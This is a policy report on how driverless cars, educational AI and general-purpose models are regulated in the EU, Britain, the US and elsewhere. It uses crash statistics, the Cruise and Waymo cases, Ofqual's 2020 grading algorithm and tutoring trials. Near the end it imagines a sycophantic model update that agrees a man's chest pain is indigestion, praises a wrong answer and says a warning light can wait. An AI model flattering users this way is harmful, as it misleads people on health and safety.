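$$t = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

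Here *v* is how much faster the driverless car is going, *β* is its maximum braking (6 metres per second squared), *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds it may take to react, and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. If the driverless car is going 60 km/h faster than the car that cuts in, *t* is about 1.6 seconds. (The other car must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.)

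An engineer can check that on a test track. But no track can reproduce everything that happens in a city, so judging whether a risk is unreasonable depends heavily on the manufacturer's documents. An authority that relies on them could miss a danger the manufacturer leaves out, as American officials did with the 737 MAX.

Approval doesn't give a company the right to run a taxi service, because member states still regulate traffic and local transport. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) also keeps the EU limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for robotaxis, but removes it for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Starting with the slowest use is sensible, since a mistake at low speed in a car park rarely kills anyone. Seventeen European countries have agreed to coordinate tests across their borders, according to Euronews'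 *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026).

### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical rules. In the first, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. In the second, the United States, China and Canada voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which doesn't oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

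The regulation for the 1958 group isn't in force yet. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the parties have six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will probably take effect in late January 2027, because more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of the 62) would have to object to stop it.

New global rules will require driverless vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, record safety data in the vehicle and keep monitoring the vehicle on the road. Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on this management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

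The central document is a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A manufacturer can therefore use whatever evidence suits its design. But an assessor may approve a well-organised argument without finding out whether the car drives well, and Europe's platform audits have the same problem. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the UN rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

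Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the same tests, but the least demanding authority can then set the standard for everyone. The road-safety group ETSC raises a similar objection to Tesla's hands-off driving system, which still needs a driver to supervise it. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC warns that an EU committee meeting in private could allow the system across the whole Union on the basis of a single national approval.

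### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle that has passed the technical checks for type approval also needs government authorisation as self-driving. The Act requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk or asleep.

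Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the police can't prosecute the person in the driver's seat. The regulator can instead fine the company, demand changes, or suspend the authorisation. A firm that runs cars with nobody in charge on board, such as a robotaxi service, also needs an operator's licence.

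The Act makes it a crime for the company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information from it. It also creates inspectors who can investigate incidents. Much like air-accident investigators, they try to find out what went wrong, not to assign blame. People may speak more freely to investigators who aren't building a case against them.

All of this is untested. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. It brought forward the start of a separate permit scheme to spring 2026. That scheme covers taxi-like and bus-like pilot services without a safety driver.

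| System | Before the public rides | After something goes wrong | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The maker certifies its own vehicle | Crash reports, investigations, recalls | Rules on driving behaviour at an early stage |
| California | Permits in stages from two agencies | Limits on the fleet, suspended permits | In force |
| EU | Type approval, plus national permission to operate | Reports to the approval authority | In force, with a limit on numbers for robotaxis |
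| UN rules (1958 agreement) | Type approval that other parties accept | Monitoring and reports | Expected in force in January 2027 |
| Britain | Authorisation, plus a licence for the operator | Independent inspectors, fines, suspension | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

All these systems have to deal with a statistical problem that Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, set out for the research organisation RAND in 2016. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly that dangerous, so that the chance of a death in any one mile is *F* = 0.0000000109. The chance that the fleet drives *n* miles without a death is then

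$$(1-F)^n$$

To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, a tester needs this chance to fall to 5%. A long run without a death would then be hard to explain as luck. Solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{0.0000000109} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance, assuming nobody dies. One death raises that distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

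The test would also reject most fleets that are only slightly safer than people. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have only about a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with 74% for a fleet with a rate 90% below. To show a 20% improvement properly, a company would need to drive about 5 billion miles, according to RAND's figure in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

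The EU's rules give an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. At 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, a lower rate than the American average. To demonstrate it by driving, a company would need about 750 million miles without a death.

Injuries are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula a fleet would need to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury. The 100 cars could drive that far in just over two months. This is a good argument for granting permits in stages. A regulator could let a company run 100 cars until it has shown a low injury rate, and then allow more, which would gradually produce the evidence on deaths.

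Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025, less than half of the 275 million. The total has probably passed 275 million since then. Waymo now owns roughly 3,900 cars, judging by the share of its fleet covered by a recent federal investigation. If each car drives 150 miles a day, the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

But Waymo can't pass the simplest form of the test, because at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars by September 2025. In both cases someone else had driven into the Waymo, but a fair comparison has to include these deaths because the human figure includes deaths regardless of who was to blame.

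The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. Waymo has changed its software many times, and a mile driven by an old version is weaker evidence about the new one. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion for safety engineers, considers the assumption useful as a best case, because it exposes claims that have far too little evidence even then. The same contributor objects that RAND's approach considers only the miles, although developers always have other reasons to think a car is safe. The contributor studies how much driving adds to that earlier confidence. Including the earlier evidence makes the problem less hopeless than 275 million miles suggests, but an authority then has to judge how much confidence the company's simulations and track tests deserve.

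### How good is Waymo's crash record?

Waymo's researchers have counted less severe crashes because there are too few deaths to compare. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human drivers' crashes in the same areas. They left out motorways, gave more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most, and adjusted for injury crashes not reported to the police. They counted every crash, regardless of fault.

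Waymo had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were few of these crashes. Waymo also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In February 2026 it reported a 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes over the full 127 million miles.

Waymo employees wrote the study, but outsiders can check much of it because its crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires. Without that requirement, the public would have to rely on Waymo's own account. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re found a similar pattern, with 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, though Waymo employees also helped write that study.

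Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written two books on the safety of automated vehicles, lists common problems with such comparisons in another *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* post. Some count only crashes that were mostly the driverless car's fault, or only claims that an insurer paid. Others compare driving in easy conditions with an average that includes dangerous ones. Kusano's study doesn't limit its count to crashes that were mostly the driverless car's fault, and its adjustments for place reduce the mismatch in driving conditions. Swiss Re's figures are more exposed to the problem with claims. Neither study compares Waymo with a sober, attentive driver in a new car, who would be harder to beat.

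Koopman's more basic objection is that an average can hide "risk hot-spots". A fleet could injure fewer people overall and still drive negligently in one situation, or shift risk from passengers to pedestrians. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that they are safe around a particular group, such as children getting off a bus.

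### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides at any hour, although the city's fire department had complained that their cars kept getting in its way. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was heading to an emergency. The DMV investigated and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime, and Cruise agreed.

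On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV said that Cruise hadn't shown or mentioned the dragging, and that the DMV had learned of it later from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that the company's staff had tried to, but that a bad internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that the staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

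The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise then stopped operating driverless cars across the country and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision.

The penalties came much later, were small, and mattered less to Cruise than losing its permits. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. That November it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

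An approval test might well have missed the fault. To catch it, the test would have needed to include another car throwing a person in front of the vehicle, and to continue after the vehicle had stopped. Even a perfect test of the car couldn't have shown whether Cruise would be candid about a crash. The DMV found that out only because Cruise had a duty to report and federal officials had seen the full video.

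The case also shows how much crash reporting depends on who writes the report. The EU requires driverless cars to record collisions, emergency manoeuvres and the software version in use, and protect the data from tampering. Britain intends to let inspectors read such records directly, so they wouldn't need to rely on the company's account or its internet connection.

### Waymo and the school buses

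American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) describes a defect that could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping. Waymo updated its software and told NHTSA that every affected car had the fix by 17 November. It filed a formal recall on 10 December. For software, a recall can be little more than paperwork about an update that the cars already have.

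The fix may not have worked. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 cars. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date of the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents isn't public and that the inquiry isn't a finding against Waymo.

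Schools in Austin recorded 19 school-bus violations by Waymo vehicles and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March. Both could be true, since most of the later incidents may have happened between November and March. But a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and report it, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a check of Waymo's own recordings, which NHTSA can demand.

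An approval test could easily have caught this fault, unlike the problem in the Cruise crash. Stopping for a school bus is an obvious thing to test in the United States, and the test would take an afternoon. The authority could also have repeated it on the updated software before Waymo put the cars back on school routes. Under self-certification, the cars kept driving for almost a year before NHTSA formally asked whether the repair had worked.

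The reporting order didn't reveal the problem either, because it covers only crashes, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix* notes that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Officials learned of the violations from bystanders and from cameras on the buses. In Austin, the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running. Waymo refused, and the city couldn't suspend the company's operations, because Texas law leaves the regulation of driverless cars to the state.

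A regulator that collects only crash reports may miss dangerous driving until it hurts somebody. California has started to fill this gap with a law that took effect in July 2026. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must pass on to the DMV.

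## How is AI in education checked?

In Europe and the United States, no public authority has to approve an AI tutor, marking tool or exam monitor before a school starts using it. Several authorities can step in later over exam standards, personal data or false advertising, but none routinely checks whether a product helps children learn. The EU will treat some school AI as high-risk from December 2027, and England is planning a certification scheme. A short test before sale could measure how often a tool marks unfairly, but it would reveal much less about how a year with an AI tutor affects a child.

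### Who can step in

Drug laws were a response to deaths that doctors could count, whereas it is much harder to notice when a pupil learns less than she could have. Governments have mostly let schools choose their own materials. Some, including Japan's, approve textbooks, but officials review the content without testing whether pupils learn from it.

In Denmark, each school's board approves teaching resources, according to Eurydice. The Danish Ministry of Children and Education's *AI miniguide* (2026) calls for a legal assessment, a risk assessment and an ethical and educational assessment before an AI product is used in the classroom. These assessments are demanding for boards made up largely of parents.

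| Overseer | What it can compel | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Exam regulator, such as England's Ofqual | Exam boards must follow its rules or face fines of up to 10% of turnover | Software used in ordinary lessons |
| School inspectors, such as England's Ofsted | Schools must admit inspectors and show records | The product and its maker |
| Data protection authority | Information, audits, an end to unlawful use of data, fines | Whether the product teaches or marks well |
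| Consumer agency, such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Evidence for advertising claims, changes in practice | Products whose makers promise little |
| Purchasing department | Whatever the supplier accepts in the contract | Suppliers outside the contract |

Ofqual doesn't let exam boards use AI as the only marker of a pupil's work, and has consulted on how to regulate on-screen exams. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53% accurate.

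Buyers can set conditions without a new law. In *DfE official hopes to improve ‘nightmare’ MIS procurement*, Dyson (2026) quotes an official at England's Department for Education (DfE) as saying that firms left off its list of approved suppliers of school management software would not have "agreed to treat schools fairly".

Data protection authorities have the strongest powers over products already in schools. In 2022 Denmark's authority ordered the municipality of Helsingør to stop using Google's laptops and software in its schools because the municipality hadn't assessed the risks properly, though the authority suspended the ban within two months. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has preferred cooperation. The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) reports on audits of 28 education technology firms. The audits were voluntary, according to Mills & Reeve's *Edtech* (2026).

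Even among these volunteers, 70% couldn't show that the school or child had agreed to extra uses of pupils' data, such as product development, according to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*. Freeths' *The ICO’s edtech audit* reports that some had added AI features without safeguards. The firms accepted 98% of the ICO's 596 recommendations, so the audits probably did some good. But the ICO didn't name the firms, so schools can't find out whether they use one of them. England has up to 1,200 such businesses, and the number audited was about 2% of that.

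### What the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act lists four uses in education as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, placing them at a level of education, and monitoring them for cheating during tests. Makers will generally assess these systems themselves, as with most other stand-alone uses on the Act's list.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify educational AI largely by what its results are for. A tool that marks work counting towards a final grade is high-risk, but a tutor that only gives feedback isn't, unless its reports are also meant to help teachers decide grades. As with medical software, the classification depends on the maker's stated purpose, so a teacher could still use scores from a tutor sold "for feedback only" to decide grades.

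The draft also leaves out software that checks homework for plagiarism, because pupils do the work unsupervised. This is hard to justify to pupils, since a false accusation over coursework can harm them as much as one over an exam. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Newer detectors may do better, but the draft guidelines wouldn't require their sellers to prove it.

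Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera system that shows a teacher which pupils look bored is illegal. The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it probably doesn't cover software that infers sadness from a pupil's typed messages.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the uses of AI whose high-risk duties the EU has postponed, so these duties will not yet apply when the school year begins in autumn 2027. Until they do, a school that wants a marking tool's error rates has to ask for them in the contract, but data protection law already limits fully automated decisions about pupils.

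### The grading algorithm that the regulator wrote

When the pandemic closed English schools in 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams and told Ofqual to keep grades in line with earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers for two things: the grade each pupil would probably have got, and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, it used only the ranking. A formula set how many pupils at a school could get each grade:

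$$P = C + r(q - p)$$

Here *C* is the share of the school's recent pupils who reached the grade. Based on national results, pupils' earlier exams predict a share of *q* for the 2020 group and *p* for the recent pupils. The proportion of the 2020 group whose earlier results Ofqual could find is *r*.

Suppose 10% of a school's recent pupils got an A or better in maths, when their earlier results predicted 15%. The 2020 group is stronger, with a prediction of 20%, and Ofqual has earlier results for 80% of them. Then *P* = 10 + 0.8 × (20 − 15) = 14%, or 7 pupils in a year group of 50. If the teachers had given 12 pupils an A, the five ranked lowest of those 12 dropped to a B, however good their work was. (The real model also made a final national adjustment.)

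In the A-level results of 13 August, Ofqual's formula lowered 39% of the teachers' grades and raised about 2%. Strong pupils at schools with weak past results had most to lose, because the formula gave those schools few top grades. Among the poorest group of pupils, the share with a C or better was 10.4 percentage points lower than under the teachers' grades, compared with 8.3 points lower among the richest. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous, and private schools have more such classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points at private schools that year and by about 2 points at comprehensives.

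Ofqual had a reasonable aim, since teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% to 38% in one year. But after protests and threats of legal action, the government abandoned the algorithm on 17 August and gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. By then, universities had turned some applicants away.

Nobody outside Ofqual had checked the system properly. Ofqual tested its model on 2019 results but had no teacher rankings for that year, so it ranked the pupils by their actual exam marks. The test therefore left out the teacher rankings, one of the least reliable inputs. The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts in the spring, but they declined to sign a confidentiality agreement that they thought would stop them from commenting. Ofqual published its full technical account on results day.

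An independent overseer might have caught the favourable treatment of small classes. It is less clear that an approval test would have stopped the algorithm, because Ofqual had compared groups of pupils and found no sign that the model introduced bias. Many pupils objected to having their grades limited by how other people had done at their school, which such a comparison can't measure.

### Exam monitors

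Universities also used software in 2020 to watch students taking exams at home. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, complained that the program Proctorio often couldn't find her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to prove that it hadn't discriminated.

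The university then produced an analysis of exam logs. In October 2023 the institute concluded that her skin colour hadn't caused the problems in her case, but that the university had discriminated by handling her complaint carelessly. This doesn't rule out that the software discriminates against other students. The decision came about three years after the exams, and the institute's decisions aren't binding. A tester could have checked the software before the first exam by asking a few hundred volunteers with different skin tones to log in under ordinary lighting.

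Another test is whether the software catches cheating. In a small experiment at the University of Twente, 30 students took an exam under Proctorio, and the software flagged none of the six who had been instructed to cheat and did so. With so few cheaters, its true detection rate could still be as high as 39%, but even that would be a weak justification for filming every student's bedroom.

The AI Act will treat exam monitoring as high-risk, but the draft guidelines would exempt a separate tool that checks a student's identity by scanning their face, because a human decides what to do with a mismatch. If the tool works worse on dark skin, some dark-skinned students would start the exam late or flustered even with a human making that decision.

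### England's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, is unusually specific about what school chatbots should do. They should offer hints before answers, show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt, and tell teachers how often each pupil gets the chatbot to do the thinking. They should avoid flattery and phrases such as "I think", which could make them seem human. They should also end a session at a time limit that the pupil can't bypass, and alert the school's safeguarding lead to signs of distress, including late-night use.

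An inspector could check many of these standards in an afternoon by posing as a pupil and asking the chatbot for answers. Others conflict. A product has to watch every child for loneliness and distress while storing as little personal data as possible, and a pupil who learns that the chatbot reports to staff may stop confiding in it. Under the standards, developers should also prevent "long-term developmental harm", which nobody can test for before a product is on sale.

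Firms don't have to comply, but according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026), a minister said in April that the department encourages them to. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* reports that the government rejected calls for clear standards covering all classroom technology. The government went further on 10 November, when it opened a consultation on certifying products, including AI tutors. Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and might make it compulsory if few firms join. Products would have to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

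The department would then be judging products in which it has a stake, a milder version of Ofqual's position in 2020. It plans an AI tutoring programme for disadvantaged pupils, and *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that human tutors fear the tools will lack human oversight. Oak National Academy, a public body that the department funds, has already said that its own tools exceed the standards, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards* (Urquhart). The department's own record is also flawed. The ICO's *Department for Education warned after gambling companies benefit from learning records database* (2022) describes how the department gave a screening company access to pupils' records, which the company used to check gamblers' ages.

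Outside testers who publish their results would reduce the conflict. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten school platforms, told Parliament that checks should cover both the systems' documents and their behaviour.

### What would an approval test measure?

Error rates by group are an obvious measure for AI used in marking and exam monitoring, and a tester could measure them in weeks. A tester could also record what data a product sends to its maker. Effects on learning take longer to measure, and a short test can show the opposite of the long-term effect.

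In a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two maths helpers built on GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam, which they took without the chatbot. A version that gave teacher-designed hints raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as those of students without AI. An approval test that measured only practice would have passed both products. The result supports the English rule about hints as protection against harm, not as a way to raise attainment.

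Other trials had better results. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from an active-learning class on the same material. However, each student had only one lesson with the tutor and took the test straight afterwards. In Nigeria, a World Bank team (2025) found gains of about 0.3 standard deviations after six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot. The comparison group got no extra sessions, so the gain includes the effect of more teaching time.

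In a 2025 British trial with 165 pupils at five secondary schools, human tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM drafted. Pupils who had LearnLM's help solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils with human tutors alone, a gap that could be due to chance. In 2026 a team that again included Bastani reported on a five-month programming course in Taiwan. Students whose AI tutor chose problems to suit them scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than students who got problems in a fixed order. Both groups had an AI tutor, so the trial doesn't show whether students do better with one than without.

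Small effects need big trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

pupils in each group. For an effect of 0.3, that is about 180. For 0.1, it is 1,600, and if the trial assigns whole classes of 25, whose pupils tend to resemble each other, the number could rise to more than 7,000. Even 0.1 may be optimistic. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) found an average effect of 0.06 across 141 large trials of all kinds of school programmes.

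A start-up can't pay for a trial that size before its first sale, and its product would have changed by the time the trial ended. A certifier could instead approve a tutor for two years based on the quick tests, and renew the certificate only if pupils did no worse on exams taken without AI.

### Norway restricts the pupils instead

Norway restricted AI in schools without waiting for such evidence. Since the school year that began in August 2026, pupils aged 6 to 13 should generally not use generative AI, and those aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, according to South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026). The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued that young children might skip important steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* contrasts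 this with the United Arab Emirates, which is making AI compulsory in schools, and notes that Japan advised special caution for under-13s in 2023.

An age limit is easy to run because officials don't have to judge hundreds of products. But it keeps young children away from well-designed tutors as well as bad ones. The Turkish trial somewhat supports the prime minister's worry, although its students were teenagers. Norway's falling test scores support it less, because the country's sharp drop in the international PISA maths test came in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared.

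The government could have learned more by introducing the limit in half the municipalities a year before the rest. Because the limit started everywhere at once, researchers will struggle to separate its effect from those of the smartphone ban and other changes in Norwegian schools.

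## Should there be one AI regulator or several sector regulators?

A mixture would probably work best, with sector regulators judging AI products and one national or EU body testing the general-purpose models those products are built on. Health, transport and education need different checks, but products in all three can run on the same model.

| Feature | Health | Transport | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
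| Is the product identifiable? | Yes for a scan reader, hardly for a general chatbot | Yes, a vehicle with a known software version | Yes for a marking tool, often not for a chatbot that pupils use at home |
| How soon does harm show? | From minutes (a missed heart attack) to years (a missed cancer) | Usually at once | On results day for marks, after months or years for learning |
| Can anyone measure outcomes? | Yes, if hospitals keep the records | Injuries fairly soon, deaths only after a huge distance | Marking errors yes, effects on learning slowly |
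| Does a gate already exist? | Yes for many medical devices, though often a light one | Yes in the EU and California, no under US federal law | No |
| How often does the system change? | Seldom for some devices, often for chatbots | With each software update | Whenever the supplier changes the model |
| Who can complain? | Patients and staff, if they know AI was involved | Passengers, other road users, police | Pupils and parents, who rarely see how a tool reached a mark |

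Staged permits suit driverless cars because crashes are visible and an authority can stop a whole fleet the same day. They would work badly for an AI tutor. A regulator that allowed the tutor into ten schools and waited for signs of harm might see nothing for a year, and by then the supplier could have replaced the model. A temporary certificate that depends on later exam results would suit a tutor better.

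Approval before sale suits AI that reads medical scans because hospitals hold thousands of old scans with known diagnoses, so a company can test its product in days. Exam boards hold old scripts with agreed marks, which can be used to test AI marking tools in a similar way. In this respect a marking tool is more like a scan reader than like an AI tutor, though marking tools and tutors are both used in education, so the sector is only a rough guide to which power a regulator needs.

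A regulator that waits for complaints will do better in transport than in education. A bystander can film a driverless car passing a stopped school bus, but errors by an AI marking tool are harder to see, so school inspectors would have to re-mark a sample of work themselves. They would have to do this before university places are decided, because withdrawing the tool later would not restore a place that a pupil had already lost.

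### The case for sector regulators

Baroness Lloyd, a British technology minister, made the usual argument for sector regulators in a June 2026 House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament. She said that AI has a wide range of uses and that regulators already understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors. The government therefore wants to regulate most AI "at the point of use".

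Finished products are a strong case for sector regulators. A model's error rate of one answer in 200 hardly matters in a pub quiz, may be tolerable in homework help that a teacher checks, and is alarming in advice on drug doses. A medicines regulator knows how often doctors and pharmacists make dosing mistakes, so it can compare the model with them. It can also already order a recall, whereas a new agency would first need a statute. Having several regulators also makes capture harder, because a company would have to win over each of them.

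But a sector regulator usually has power only over the company selling the product or the institution using it. If the fault lies in a model that another company built, the regulator may be able to punish only the hospital or school that used it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the British Parliament, argues that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems.

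### The case for a general regulator

The committee's main objection to the sector approach is that it can leave people with no regulator responsible for their problem. One of its examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. In Britain the equality regulator can act if the software discriminates, and the Information Commissioner's Office can act if it misuses personal data. Neither is generally responsible for checking whether the software works. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", according to Computer Weekly.

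Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants one AI regulator that sets policy and has the power to enforce it, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Holmes proposes a milder option, an AI Authority that would coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps and monitor risks to the whole system. This authority could discover that no regulator checks disciplinary software, for example, but another body would still need the power to check it.

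Engineers who can test AI are scarce, and a dozen regulators can't all hire good ones. In 2024 the British government announced £10 million to build regulators' AI skills. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, so an equal split would have given each less than £800,000.

### One model in a clinic, a classroom and a car

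Suppose a developer sells an assistant built on its own general-purpose model. A man asks it about his chest pain, and his daughter uses it to learn fractions. The voice assistant in their car runs on the same model.

In the EU, the AI Office supervises the model and the developer's own assistant. If the developer markets a version for diagnosing heart disease, that version becomes a medical device, and a notified body and national authorities oversee it instead. The AI Office still supervises the tutor, but a national authority supervises a school's use of it.

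A car comes under vehicle approval, and very little of the AI Act applies to it directly. Whether its voice assistant counts as high-risk still depends on what the assistant can do. The European Parliament and Council decided in the 2026 amendments that AI used only for convenience or to assist the user isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that chooses music is therefore outside the high-risk category, but one that can switch off the headlights is probably in it.

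Suppose an update makes the model too ready to agree with people, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it. The assistant agrees with the man that his pain is probably indigestion and praises the girl's wrong answer. In the car, it agrees that a warning light can wait.

Suppose the health, education and transport authorities each normally get 9 complaints a month about products using the model, and this month each gets 14. Chance alone would produce 14 or more about 7% of the time, so each authority might reasonably wait. But a body that saw all the complaints would see a rise from 27 to 42, and chance would produce a total that high less than 0.5% of the time.

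This works only if each complaint can be traced to a model and version, which patients and parents usually don't know. A law could require the maker of every product to add those details to complaints. The EU doesn't yet collect all incident reports in one place. Developers must tell the AI Office about serious incidents involving the high-risk systems it supervises, but reports of injuries from medical devices go mainly to the device authorities, and vehicles have separate rules.

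A general regulator would be less useful for deciding what to do next. Its engineers might find that the model now agrees with 8% of false statements instead of 5%, but whether that increase justifies withdrawing the model depends on how it is used. A device authority might suspend the heart-disease version at once, while a school could probably wait a week for a repair.

Neither kind of regulator fully covers the father's question by itself. He used the ordinary assistant, which medical device law doesn't apply to. The EU at least has an authority responsible for the assistant, the AI Office, but it has few specific duties to enforce because the AI Act doesn't list general health advice as a high-risk use.

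### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

British governments have kept the sector approach, while parliamentary committees have become steadily less happy with it. In 2020 an official review of standards in public life concluded that the country didn't need a new AI regulator but that every existing regulator had to adapt, as ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported. The Conservative government took the same position in a March 2023 policy paper, which Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* describes. A year later the Commons science committee still thought the approach was right, but it warned that gaps could emerge and told the next government to be ready to legislate, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

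Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models. The government's programme of May 2026 contained no bill to introduce them, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. Ministers instead wrote to 19 regulators in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe AI. They also announced powers to relax existing rules temporarily so that companies can test new products under supervision (RPC, *UK AI regulation*). Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single regulator, asked why the government had dropped its promise. Baroness Lloyd answered by repeating the case for sector regulation.

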